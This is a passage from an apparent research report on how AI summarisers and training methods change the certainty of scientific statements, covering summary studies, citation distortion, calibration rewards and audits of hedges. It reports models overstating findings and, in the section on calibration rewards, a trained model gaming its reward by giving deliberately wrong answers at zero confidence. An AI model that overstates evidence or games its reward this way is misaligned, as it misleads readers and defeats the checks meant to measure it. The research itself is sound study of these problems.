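They also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. The experts were writing for other doctors, so a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often than they did.

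Many of the broadened conclusions still contained "may" or "suggests", so these figures don't measure lost hedges. A summary can keep its hedge and still claim more than the original. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and the present tense is often fine when a result is well established.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty directly and used newer models. They asked models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers or rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*, and to paraphrase or simplify sentences from radiology reports. Another model judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. People often disagree about such judgments, but the judging model matched a group's average opinion better than a typical member did.

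The table shows two of these tasks for the largest model that Belem and colleagues tested from each of three companies.

| Model | News rewrite more certain | News rewrite less certain | Radiology paraphrase more certain | Radiology paraphrase less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

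GPT-5.4 weakened news sentences twice as often as it strengthened them, so models don't always overstate claims. But weakening a well-supported finding is a form of overmarking.

Conjectures seem to be at particular risk. The main experiment used five mostly smaller models, and four of them strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences. Some of this is unavoidable, since a very uncertain sentence has more room to become stronger than weaker. But the same models weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain sentences, which had as much room to become weaker.

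A small change in wording can remove a hedge. A radiologist wrote that a heart "appears top normal in size", and an AI model turned this into "The heart is a normal size." A research finding that a strong social media presence "may be more important" for a fashion model's career than a top agency became a claim that it "can matter more". "Can" asserts that this does sometimes happen, even though it looks like a hedge.

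Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own output five times. Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first round, while in radiology reports it built up over the rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words expressing certainty or doubt, which may have given the model more to remove each time.

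Asking models to be accurate does not reliably solve the problem. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Belem and colleagues had more success when they told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty stopped the models from overstating certainty more often than they understated it, and they still made both errors at about the same rate. It makes sense to include that instruction, but someone still has to compare the summary with the source.

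The two studies also disagree about whether reducing the randomness of a model's output helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the least random setting, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. The studies measured different things in different models, so both may be right, but this setting is not a reliable way to preserve hedges.

### How different readers take a general statement

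A statement can also gain strength without any change in its wording, because readers differ in how broadly they interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate 18 research conclusions, each phrased as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

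On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. A biologist who writes "gut bacteria influence Parkinson's" may therefore mean something narrower than her readers understand, and a model that summarises her paper may interpret it even more broadly.

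The researchers also asked how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek's answers mostly matched theirs, but ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged generic statement 52% of the time. One of its answers included the explanation that hedging "can dilute the message". These answers came from a questionnaire, so they don't show what ChatGPT-5 does when it summarises a paper, but they fit the pattern that Peters and Chin-Yee found in earlier models.

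### From hypothesis to fact by citation

People were stating hypotheses as facts long before chatbots existed. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Greenberg searched 766 papers, found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules in this disease, and mapped 675 citations between them.

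One part of the belief was that beta amyloid accumulates before other abnormalities appear. An early paper said only that certain deposits "may represent early changes". A 2006 paper cited it but stated as fact that such deposits precede the formation of vacuoles, or holes, in the muscle fibres, although no experiment had tested this in the meantime. Greenberg calls this change from hypothesis to fact *citation transmutation*.

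27 papers presented the idea about timing as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, and supported it with 37 citations. Nine of those citations led to papers that contained no statement about timing. Greenberg calls these *dead end citations*. A reader who saw one would reasonably have assumed that there was evidence for the idea.

The wider belief gained authority in other ways too:

- *Citation bias.* Ten papers had reported experiments on whether the molecules were present. The four best-known supportive ones, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the citations to this evidence. Six papers that weakened or contradicted the belief shared the other 6%.
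- *Amplification.* Papers cited reviews that contained no new data. Of all the chains of citations that supported the belief, 95% ran through four reviews by the same research group.
- *Citation diversion.* One study found none of the proteins in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" with them in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation.

Greenberg also obtained nine research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. Eight contained citation bias or unsupported facts of this kind. One used the supposed timing as a reason to study beta amyloid, and cited a paper that had presented the timing only as a hypothesis. An unmarked conjecture can therefore attract money that might have gone to testing a rival idea.

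Greenberg studied how the belief spread and did not test whether it was true. He also chose this belief because it mattered to patients, so we can't use his figures to estimate how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a "frenzy of mutual citation" among supporters of a lung operation for patients whose bowel cancer has spread. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two popular beliefs about irrigation through thousands of documents. But researchers are most likely to trace beliefs they already doubt, so these cases may not be typical.

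*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) describes a check that gives a better estimate of the usual error rate. Of 3,347 citing statements in leading psychology journals, about 19% left out important nuances or misrepresented the earlier work.

Chen and colleagues used software to compare 13 million citing sentences with the papers they cited. They found a "telephone effect": if one paper describes an original finding loosely, later papers that cite both tend to describe it loosely too, although their writers could have checked the original. The software measures how well two sentences match in content, so a low score may reflect a lost hedge, a missing detail or a different emphasis. The study is good evidence that errors pass from paper to paper, but it doesn't show how many of them change how certain a finding sounds.

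An AI summary could easily become an imprecise intermediary between a paper and the scientists who cite it. A scientist who has read only a chatbot's account of a paper will leave out whatever the chatbot left out, and she will cite the original as if she had read it.

### News and social media

The evidence is mixed on whether journalists deserve their reputation for removing scientists' doubts. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, trained software to score how certain a finding sounds. They applied it to 6,586 findings that appeared both in a paper's abstract and in a news article, and found that the news versions sounded less certain on average. The news versions expressed more uncertainty about numbers, perhaps because journalists simplify exact figures with words such as "roughly". They also tended to sound less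 certain when the abstract had made a firm recommendation.

Pei and Jurgens also found that journalists tend to drop scientists' expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect". Both results have the same weakness, which is that the researchers kept whole sentences from abstracts but only the part of each news sentence after a verb such as "find" or "conclude". In the constructed news item, the software would process "an enzyme in the gut could trigger Parkinson's" without the word "discovered". The method may therefore make news look more cautious than it is, and it removes some of the phrases in which journalists would have reported a scientist's doubts.

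Journalists seem to change the certainty of scientific statements less often than AI models do. When Belem and colleagues applied their own measure to published news versions of the scientific sentences, 24% differed in certainty from the original, compared with 44% to 75% of the AI rewrites in their main experiment. The comparison is rough because the journalists worked from whole articles and the models from single sentences.

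On social media, confident statements can spread further than uncertain ones even if nobody edits them. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used Pei and Jurgens' software to score the uncertainty of more than two million Twitter posts about research. A post that was one standard deviation more uncertain than the same person's average received about 4% fewer retweets. People whose posts were generally one standard deviation more uncertain than other people's received about 10% fewer.

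People who retweeted were choosing which posts to pass on, not deleting hedges, because a retweet copies a post word for word. If one user writes that an enzyme "may" trigger Parkinson's and another writes that it does, the second post will probably get slightly more retweets.

The posts differed in more than their hedges, so Stavrova and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version of ten posts and showed 292 people one version of each post. People were less willing to share the uncertain versions (by 0.22 standard deviations) and trusted them less (by 0.39). But the wording was extreme. In one pair, the certain version had a study that "unequivocally demonstrates" a probiotic's benefit, while the uncertain version had a probiotic that "might potentially" have one. A single well-chosen hedge would probably reduce sharing and trust by less.

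### Which marks are likely to survive

A mark is more likely to survive if removing it takes effort. The table shows what remains of several versions of the enzyme hypothesis after the easiest cut to each.

| Mark | Example | After the easiest cut |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the top or bottom | "Some of these ideas are speculative." | The hypothesis with no mark |
| Modal verb | A bacterial enzyme may trigger Parkinson's. | A bacterial enzyme triggers Parkinson's. |
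| Opening phrase | It would be worth testing whether a bacterial enzyme triggers Parkinson's. | A bacterial enzyme triggers Parkinson's. |
| Status in the main verb | Nobody has tested whether any gut bacteria make an enzyme that cuts alpha-synuclein. | No usable claim |
| Stored record | Status: hypothesis for testing | The text without its record |

A disclaimer is the weakest option because anyone who quotes one sentence loses it. An opening phrase such as "it would be worth testing whether" is clear to the first reader, but a summariser can drop it and still have a complete claim. The version with "nobody has tested" is harder to turn into a claim. Its main clause is about the lack of a test, and the words after "whether" include "any", so they don't make sense as a statement on their own.

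A similar method works for conjectures. The sentence "Some patients have clumps of alpha-synuclein in their gut nerves, which is some evidence that Parkinson's starts there" begins with the finding, so if someone cuts it short, what remains is true. A headline writer could still turn it into "Parkinson's starts in the gut", but only by rewriting it.

Storing the status as data protects it from rewording if the data stays with the statement. *Micropublications* explains that the micropublication format, which can store a statement with its evidence, would also let authors cite a particular claim instead of a whole paper. This would have exposed Greenberg's dead end citations, because the citing authors would have had no claim about timing to link to. It would do less to prevent citation bias, since authors could still ignore the six inconvenient papers.

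Much of this is reasoning from grammar and from how people copy text. Belem and colleagues tested how often models change the certainty of ordinary scientific sentences, and whether instructions help. Peters and colleagues tested how readers respond to different wordings. Neither team compared a disclaimer, a hedge, a main verb and a stored record to see which lasts longest. That experiment would be easy to run with models and only somewhat harder with people. The models could summarise the same hypothesis repeatedly in each format.

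Until someone runs it, the safest choice is probably to put the hypothesis's status in both the sentence and a stored record. Software could then compare the two whenever someone retells the hypothesis, and flag a summary that uses "triggers" when the record marks the hypothesis "for testing".

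## Training a system to mark conjecture

A stored record can show that a mark has been lost, but the system still has to choose the right mark. Models learn how to word their answers largely in training, and much of that training discourages them from expressing doubt.

### Why ordinary training discourages marks

Developers often have people compare pairs of answers. They use the comparisons to build a *reward model*, which predicts the answer people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that people tend to rate confident-sounding answers more highly, whether or not the answers are right.

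Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and had five reward models score them. All five gave wrong answers higher scores without the hedge than with it. Their accuracy at picking the right answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when it was the hedged one.

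Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, then removed it. Afterward, the reward models gave higher scores to unhedged wording on questions they had judged correctly and to hedged wording on questions they had got wrong. This helps with questions that have known answers, but for a new hypothesis the reward model has no such knowledge to draw on.

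Tests cause a similar problem. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's article of the same name compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

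| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if each error costs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Models usually learn to reason through *reinforcement learning*. The model tries a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, training doesn't penalize overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. Its average internal confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident. Unsurprisingly, then, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge on 75.3% of models'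 wrong answers.

### Asking for wording that fits the evidence

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model. For the Parkinson's answer, the instruction might read: "State something as fact only if studies in people establish it. Write 'there is some evidence that' if the evidence is indirect or disputed, and 'it would be worth testing whether' if there is none." The model also needs to be given the evidence, from a search or a stored record.

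Instructions change models' behaviour, but not enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, told four models how each question would be scored. One version gave 75% credit for declining to answer, so guessing was better than declining only if the model was more than 75% likely to be right. The models declined more often as this threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

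Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped even when errors carried no penalty. Kalai and colleagues leave hedged answers such as "I would guess" to future work, but a test of scientific hypotheses would need to score them.

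Models can also choose the wrong words when they have the right probability. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine models describe simulated predictions using the IPCC's seven likelihood terms. The models often used a stronger term for a lower probability than for a higher one. They did so even when the prompt stated the probability, which suggests the problem is in the wording step. The study's score also penalised models for leaving terms unused, so it somewhat overstates the problem for a model that used four terms consistently. A developer can avoid the wording step by having the model report its evidence or probability and letting ordinary software look up the phrase.

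### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

In *fine-tuning*, developers continue a model's training on examples of the answers they want. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, make such examples from the model's own answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has five steps:

1. Sample an answer to a question.
2. Split it into separate statements.
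3. Measure the model's confidence in each statement by repeated sampling, as Liu and Cohan did.
4. Choose a hedge from a fixed table. For example, confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 gets "likely", and confidence above 0.90 gets "certain".
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge in it.

Researchers took ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and fine-tuned three models on the results, without needing anyone to supply the right answers. They scored how well each model's wording matched its confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. The largest model scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when only asked to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after fine-tuning. The gain carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

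This is training for faithful marking, so a model that invents the same bacterial enzyme every time would learn to call it "certain".

The phrases at the bottom of the table are also unsuitable for hypotheses, because a reader told that an idea is "almost impossible" has no reason to test it. A statement gets "almost impossible" or "impossible" when most of the other answers contradict it. One fine-tuned model answered a question about a film's director with "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". On the main test, 54% of the largest model's answers carried one of the two "impossible" phrases. Disagreement among a model's guesses shows that the guesses are unreliable, but not that any one of them is impossible.

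This is easy to repair, because Eikema and colleagues tried a different set of hedges and got slightly better results (0.80). A developer could presumably replace the lowest entries with "it would be worth testing whether", at least for ideas that are worth testing. It is less clear whether the method would work on scientific reports, because at least 98% of the training answers contained a single statement, while a Kosmos report contains up to 100.

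### Scoring stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. This requires a score that a model can't improve by exaggerating or by false modesty. The usual choice is squared error, also called the Brier score:

error = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a system's hypotheses are true 20% of the time and it words them so firmly that readers take it to be 90% confident. The error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when a hypothesis is true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 when it is false. On average that comes to

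0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65.

If its wording conveys an honest 20%, the average is

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

A stated confidence of 20% gives the lowest expected error. In general, if *p* is the chance that a statement is true and *q* is the stated confidence, the expected error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Honestly stating the chance, so that *q* = *p*, removes the second term, but the first remains because nobody can know in advance which hypotheses are true.

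Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine this score with a point for being right. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = correctness − squared error

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to reason about a question, answer it, analyse its uncertainty and state its confidence as a number. They used 20,000 questions, each supplied with a set of paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing.

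The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on correctness alone. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training and prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a prompt to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
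| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Changing the reward helped far more than changing the prompt. But confidence was still off by about 21 points on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and a new hypothesis is unfamiliar almost by definition.

Researchers have since modified the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the form of the reward and adds the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy on hard mathematics problems, so they apply the score for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and the score for confidence only to the stated confidence. Their model was as accurate as one trained the ordinary way, and its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after.

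These methods train a model to give its confidence as a number, but readers mostly see words. To score wording by squared error, a developer needs software that estimates how confident a sentence sounds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a small network that does this. Any mistakes it makes would affect the reward. If it scored "suggests" as 90% confidence, the model would learn to avoid the word even where it fits.

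### Why this reward favours repeating what is known

RLCR's reward has a serious drawback for a system that chooses what to say. If confidence is honest, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

| Statement | Chance of being true | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold hypothesis, worded too firmly | 20% | 90% | −0.45 |
| Bold hypothesis, marked honestly | 20% | 20% | 0.04 |
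| Safe restatement of a known result | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |

Marking the bold hypothesis honestly increases its reward, but repeating a known result still gets more than 20 times as much. A system trained on this reward would learn to mark its hypotheses honestly and to propose hardly any. It could also learn to make them vaguer. "Something in the gut contributes to Parkinson's" is much more likely to be true than a statement about a particular enzyme, but it is much less useful for planning an experiment.

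This isn't a flaw in the method as Damani and colleagues use it. They prove that the reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, which is what a developer wants when someone else has set the question. It becomes a problem when the system can choose its own question. None of these experiments allowed that, so the argument relies on arithmetic rather than experimental results.

Putting more weight on calibration lowers the reward for honestly marked conjecture. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) doubled the weight on squared error in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A hypothesis honestly marked as 20% likely then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets 0, so a model scores higher by giving one whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

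Tan and colleagues' model learned to do this on one set of questions. Its accuracy fell from 21% to about 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. When they trained on squared error alone, accuracy fell almost to zero. Some of the models they trained on such rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated but useless as an answer.

The system therefore needs a separate reward for proposing ideas worth testing. As a starting point, this reward could use the earlier rule for choosing tests, which subtracts a test's cost from its expected value. The hypothesis with a 2% chance of being worth $1 million would score $15,000 if its test cost $5,000. Retesting a textbook fact at the same cost would score about -$5,000, because it would teach almost nothing.

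Ma and colleagues' separation of rewards suggests a way to combine rewards for worth and accuracy. Training would reward the words that state the hypothesis for its worth, and the words that mark it for their accuracy. The model would then have no direct incentive to pick a safe hypothesis just because it is easier to mark. Someone other than the model should estimate the hypothesis's value and probability, because otherwise the model could raise its own reward by exaggerating the benefits.

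### Training against a simulated reader

A developer can also reward a model according to how its text affects a reader. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), a model writes a paragraph, and a second network simulates a reader who uses it to answer a related question by giving a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, with a penalty if the probabilities don't add up to 1.

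Suppose the paragraph is about where Parkinson's starts in a certain group of patients, and the right answer turns out to be the brain. If the paragraph leads the reader to give the brain a 50% probability, it scores log 0.5, or −0.69. If it presents the gut as settled and the reader gives the brain only 5%, it scores −3.0. The writer can improve its reward with any wording that informs the reader, including a reason for doubt or a mention of a rival hypothesis. Damani and colleagues describe a related method, LACIE, which rewards a speaker according to how confident a simulated listener takes it to be.

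This method fits the purpose of a mark better than the others do, but the simulated reader may not react as people do. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident without making their judgments more accurate. A simulated reader unaffected by length would not train the writer to keep a speculative explanation short. For hypotheses, the reader would also need a different task. A developer could ask it whether it would repeat the statement as fact and whether it would pay for a test. If a hypothesis put forward for consideration is marked well, the answers should often be "no" and "yes".

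### Substitutes for missing answers

Developers can calculate most of these rewards only if they know whether a statement is true. Trivia and mathematics problems come with answers, but most new hypotheses don't, and the experiment that would settle one may take years. Developers can use several substitutes for a known answer, each with its own bias.

A developer can train a model on papers up to some date and score its hypotheses against papers published after that date. But researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Suppose they test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. The journals will then contain 18 successes and 24 failures. A model calibrated on those papers would learn to state 43% confidence in hypotheses that are true 20% of the time. Untested hypotheses don't appear in the papers at all, and counting them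 as false would be a mistake.

Matching hypotheses to a published answer has a further problem, because several good ideas can fit the same evidence. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the conclusions from 988 finished documents, such as research papers and accident reports, and had 15 models propose hypotheses from what remained. An AI judge then compared the proposals in pairs, with the hypotheses from the original documents entered anonymously as a sixteenth competitor. The original hypotheses came fourth, so a reward for matching them would have penalised many proposals that the judge preferred. However, Bao and colleagues found that AI judges favour AI-generated hypotheses when judging novelty, so the originals may deserve a higher place.

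Experts can rate a hypothesis before anyone tests it, and can judge its worth as well as its probability. But the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study preferred familiar ideas, so a reward model trained on such ratings would probably give familiar ideas higher scores. Experts' time is also expensive.

Proof checkers can verify a formal mathematical proof with near certainty, which makes them by far the most reliable substitute. They work only for statements that someone has translated into formal language. A failed search for a proof doesn't show that a conjecture is false, so a developer who counted unproved statements as errors would penalise hard conjectures. Checkers also don't distinguish trivial theorems from important ones.

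A model's own probabilities are very easy to collect. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, used 1,323 papers, each with its published hypothesis and 15 incorrect alternatives. They gave a model the background and the research question, then measured the probability it assigned to each word of each hypothesis. The published hypothesis scored as the most probable 33.0% of the time. When they asked GPT-5 to rank the same 16 candidates, it put the published one first 16.6% of the time. Choosing at random would pick the published one 6.25% of the time.

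The best combination of model and scoring method reached 53.1%, but Rajwal and colleagues picked it from 14 after seeing the results. It used the smallest model, with one billion parameters. A model that small seems unlikely to contain the most scientific knowledge, so the score may partly reflect how authors phrase real hypotheses. The method also treats the published hypothesis as the correct one. In training, rewarding unsurprising text would push a system towards conventional ideas, a problem similar to RLCR's.

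| Substitute | What it measures | Main bias | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later-published results | Whether a test succeeded and reached print | Too few failures | Calibrating probabilities, with a correction for missing failures |
| Expert ratings | Informed opinion | Familiar ideas | Judging worth |
| Proof checkers | Whether a proof is valid | Easily formalised statements | Marking mathematical claims |
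| Internal scores | How predictable the text is | Conventional ideas and phrasing | Rough sorting before better checks |

Laboratory results for every hypothesis in a random sample would be better than any of these substitutes. Even a few hundred results would show how inaccurate the substitutes are.

### Blanket hedging and hesitant style

If training penalises overconfidence, a model may learn to hedge everything. Scoring hypotheses by squared error does little to prevent this. Suppose half of a system's hypotheses have a 5% chance of being true and half have a 35% chance. Marking each group correctly gives an average squared error of 0.1375, and marking them all "20%" gives 0.16, so separating the promising hypotheses from the weak ones reduces the error by only 0.0225. It doesn't reduce a plain measure of calibration error at all, because marking everything "20%" is already perfectly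 calibrated.

RLCR shows a milder version of this. Its calibration error was only 0.03, but a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one just 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers should therefore reward, or at least measure, how well marks separate right statements from wrong ones, as well as their average accuracy.

Mixing established facts into the training also helps. If a model marks a fact that is 95% certain as "20%", its error on that fact rises from 0.05 to 0.61, so training penalizes a model that gives everything the same low mark. But the model might then learn only two levels, one for facts and one for everything else, and fail to separate conjectures from hypotheses offered for testing.

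Developers can also choose whether a reward penalises overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues designed a range of rewards that included both kinds. In theory, a model does best under any of them by reporting its confidence honestly, but in practice the trained models mostly leaned towards the error that was penalised less. For a chatbot that advises patients, it seems sensible to lean towards doubt. The choice is harder for a research assistant, because needless hedges can lead people to reject correct ideas. In one group of an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 87% of an AI partner's correct contributions when these were unhedged and 49% when the system wrongly hedged them. The system's hedges had no statistically significant effects, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

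Training also risks teaching a model a hesitant style. To imitate raters' preference for confidence, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* rewarded a model for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". A developer who tried to correct for that preference by rewarding "may" and "perhaps" would teach the model to use them everywhere, and would fully reward the performed hesitancy that Bakhshi found in AI essays. It would be better to reward only a small set of phrases with stated meanings, only where the evidence calls for them, and to give no credit for general remarks about complexity.

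### Training status instead of probability

All the training experiments above taught models to express a probability, or to match their wording to one. None taught them to judge from the evidence behind a statement whether it is a claim, a conjecture or a hypothesis offered for testing. If the two chemists both say "25%" for their catalysts, each has an expected squared error of 0.1875, so training on that score can't teach a system to distinguish the chemist who has evidence from the one who has none.

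Training a system to mark a hypothesis's status is in one way easier than training it for truth, because the status doesn't depend on how the hypothesis turns out. A developer can check today whether the evidence on SOD2 comes from mouse studies, a correlation or a trial. The enzyme hypothesis was untested when the system wrote it, so marking it as a hypothesis for testing would still be correct if someone later found the enzyme. If the system had instead stated flatly that the enzyme exists, a reward for truth would count that lucky guess as a success.

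A developer could build the training examples by changing the evidence and keeping the hypothesis fixed. The system would see the SOD2 hypothesis with only the mouse studies, then with the correlation added, then with the genetic analysis. Specialists would assign the correct mark to each version, and the system would earn a reward for matching it. Damani and colleagues similarly removed paragraphs from their questions, but they scored the model on whether its answer was right, not on whether it had described its evidence correctly.

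The specialists would have their own biases and disagree about some marks. A model might also learn shortcuts, such as treating every sentence about mice as speculative. The training set should therefore include cases where the same evidence justifies different marks for different statements. For example, a good mouse experiment can establish a claim about mice but support only a hypothesis about people.

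## Auditing whether marks are right

A system trained on specialists' labels can still mark new reports wrongly, so someone has to check its marks. They can do this, as in training, before anyone knows whether the hypotheses are true.

### The audit step by step

1. Split the report into single statements.
2. Record how the system marked each statement, then remove the mark.
3. Collect the evidence behind each statement.
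4. Show the bare statement and its evidence to a judge, who decides whether it is a claim, a conjecture or a hypothesis for testing.
5. Compare the judge's answer with the system's mark.

Splitting a report into separate statements can easily change their meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires that readers can understand each statement by itself, and that it means the same by itself as it did in context. "It lowers T1" fails the first condition, and "SOD2 lowers T1" fails the second if the original sentence was only about a European cohort. *TriQua* (2026) describes a method for splitting text into facts while keeping the qualifiers attached to each one. It makes "not" part of the relation so that splitting the text cannot drop it.

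Auditors who borrow fact-checking software may have to change how it filters statements. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating hypotheticals as checkable could unfairly penalise a model, and uses a tool that separates verifiable statements from the rest. This filter is reasonable in a fact check, but in an audit of marks it would remove the hypotheticals, which auditors most need to examine.

The auditor should remove words that mark a statement as conjecture or claim, but keep words that limit its scope. For example, "It would be worth testing whether a bacterial enzyme triggers Parkinson's" becomes "A bacterial enzyme triggers Parkinson's", but a phrase like "in a European cohort" has to stay. The judge shouldn't see the original mark, because a judge who reads "conjecture" may agree with it.

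Judges also need rules for their field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives such rules for research on how language models work internally. If activity in one layer predicts when the model will refuse a request, researchers can claim that refusal is "decodable from this layer", but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they can claim an effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal. With these rules, a judge mostly has to identify the kind of evidence, which is easier than deciding unaided how much a study proves.

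### Two kinds of error

Suppose an audit covers 100 statements. The judge decides that 60 are findings, which the system may state as claims, and 40 are conjectures. The system marked 42 of the 100 as conjecture:

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Findings | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The system failed to mark 10 of the 40 conjectures (25%) and wrongly marked 12 of the 60 findings (20%) as conjecture. Of its 42 marks, 30 (71%) were right. A reader who took every unmarked statement as a claim would be wrong about 10 of 58 (17%).

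Two lazy systems show why the auditor has to report both error rates:

| System | Conjectures missed | Findings overmarked | Marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system above | 25% | 20% | 71% |
| Marks everything | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Marks nothing | 100% | 0% | No marks |

A system could get a perfect score by marking everything if the test counted only missed conjectures, or by marking nothing if it counted only overmarking.

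The 71% is less useful for comparing systems because it depends on the mix of findings and conjectures. Suppose the system wrote a report with 90 findings and 10 conjectures, with the same two error rates. It would mark about 18 findings and 7 or 8 conjectures, so only 29% of its marks would be right.

A hundred statements is also a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 14% to 40% for missed conjectures and from 12% to 32% for overmarked findings, so this audit couldn't reliably distinguish the system from one that misses 35% of conjectures.

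A full audit would use all three statuses. Presenting the invented enzyme as a conjecture is an error, but a smaller one than presenting it as a claim. It would be best to publish the whole three-by-three table and let readers decide how much each error matters.

### Why auditors need logs and code

An auditor who has only the finished report can't properly collect the evidence behind it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested this on papers by two AI research systems, looking for four faults: poorly chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics, and reporting only the experiments that turned out well.

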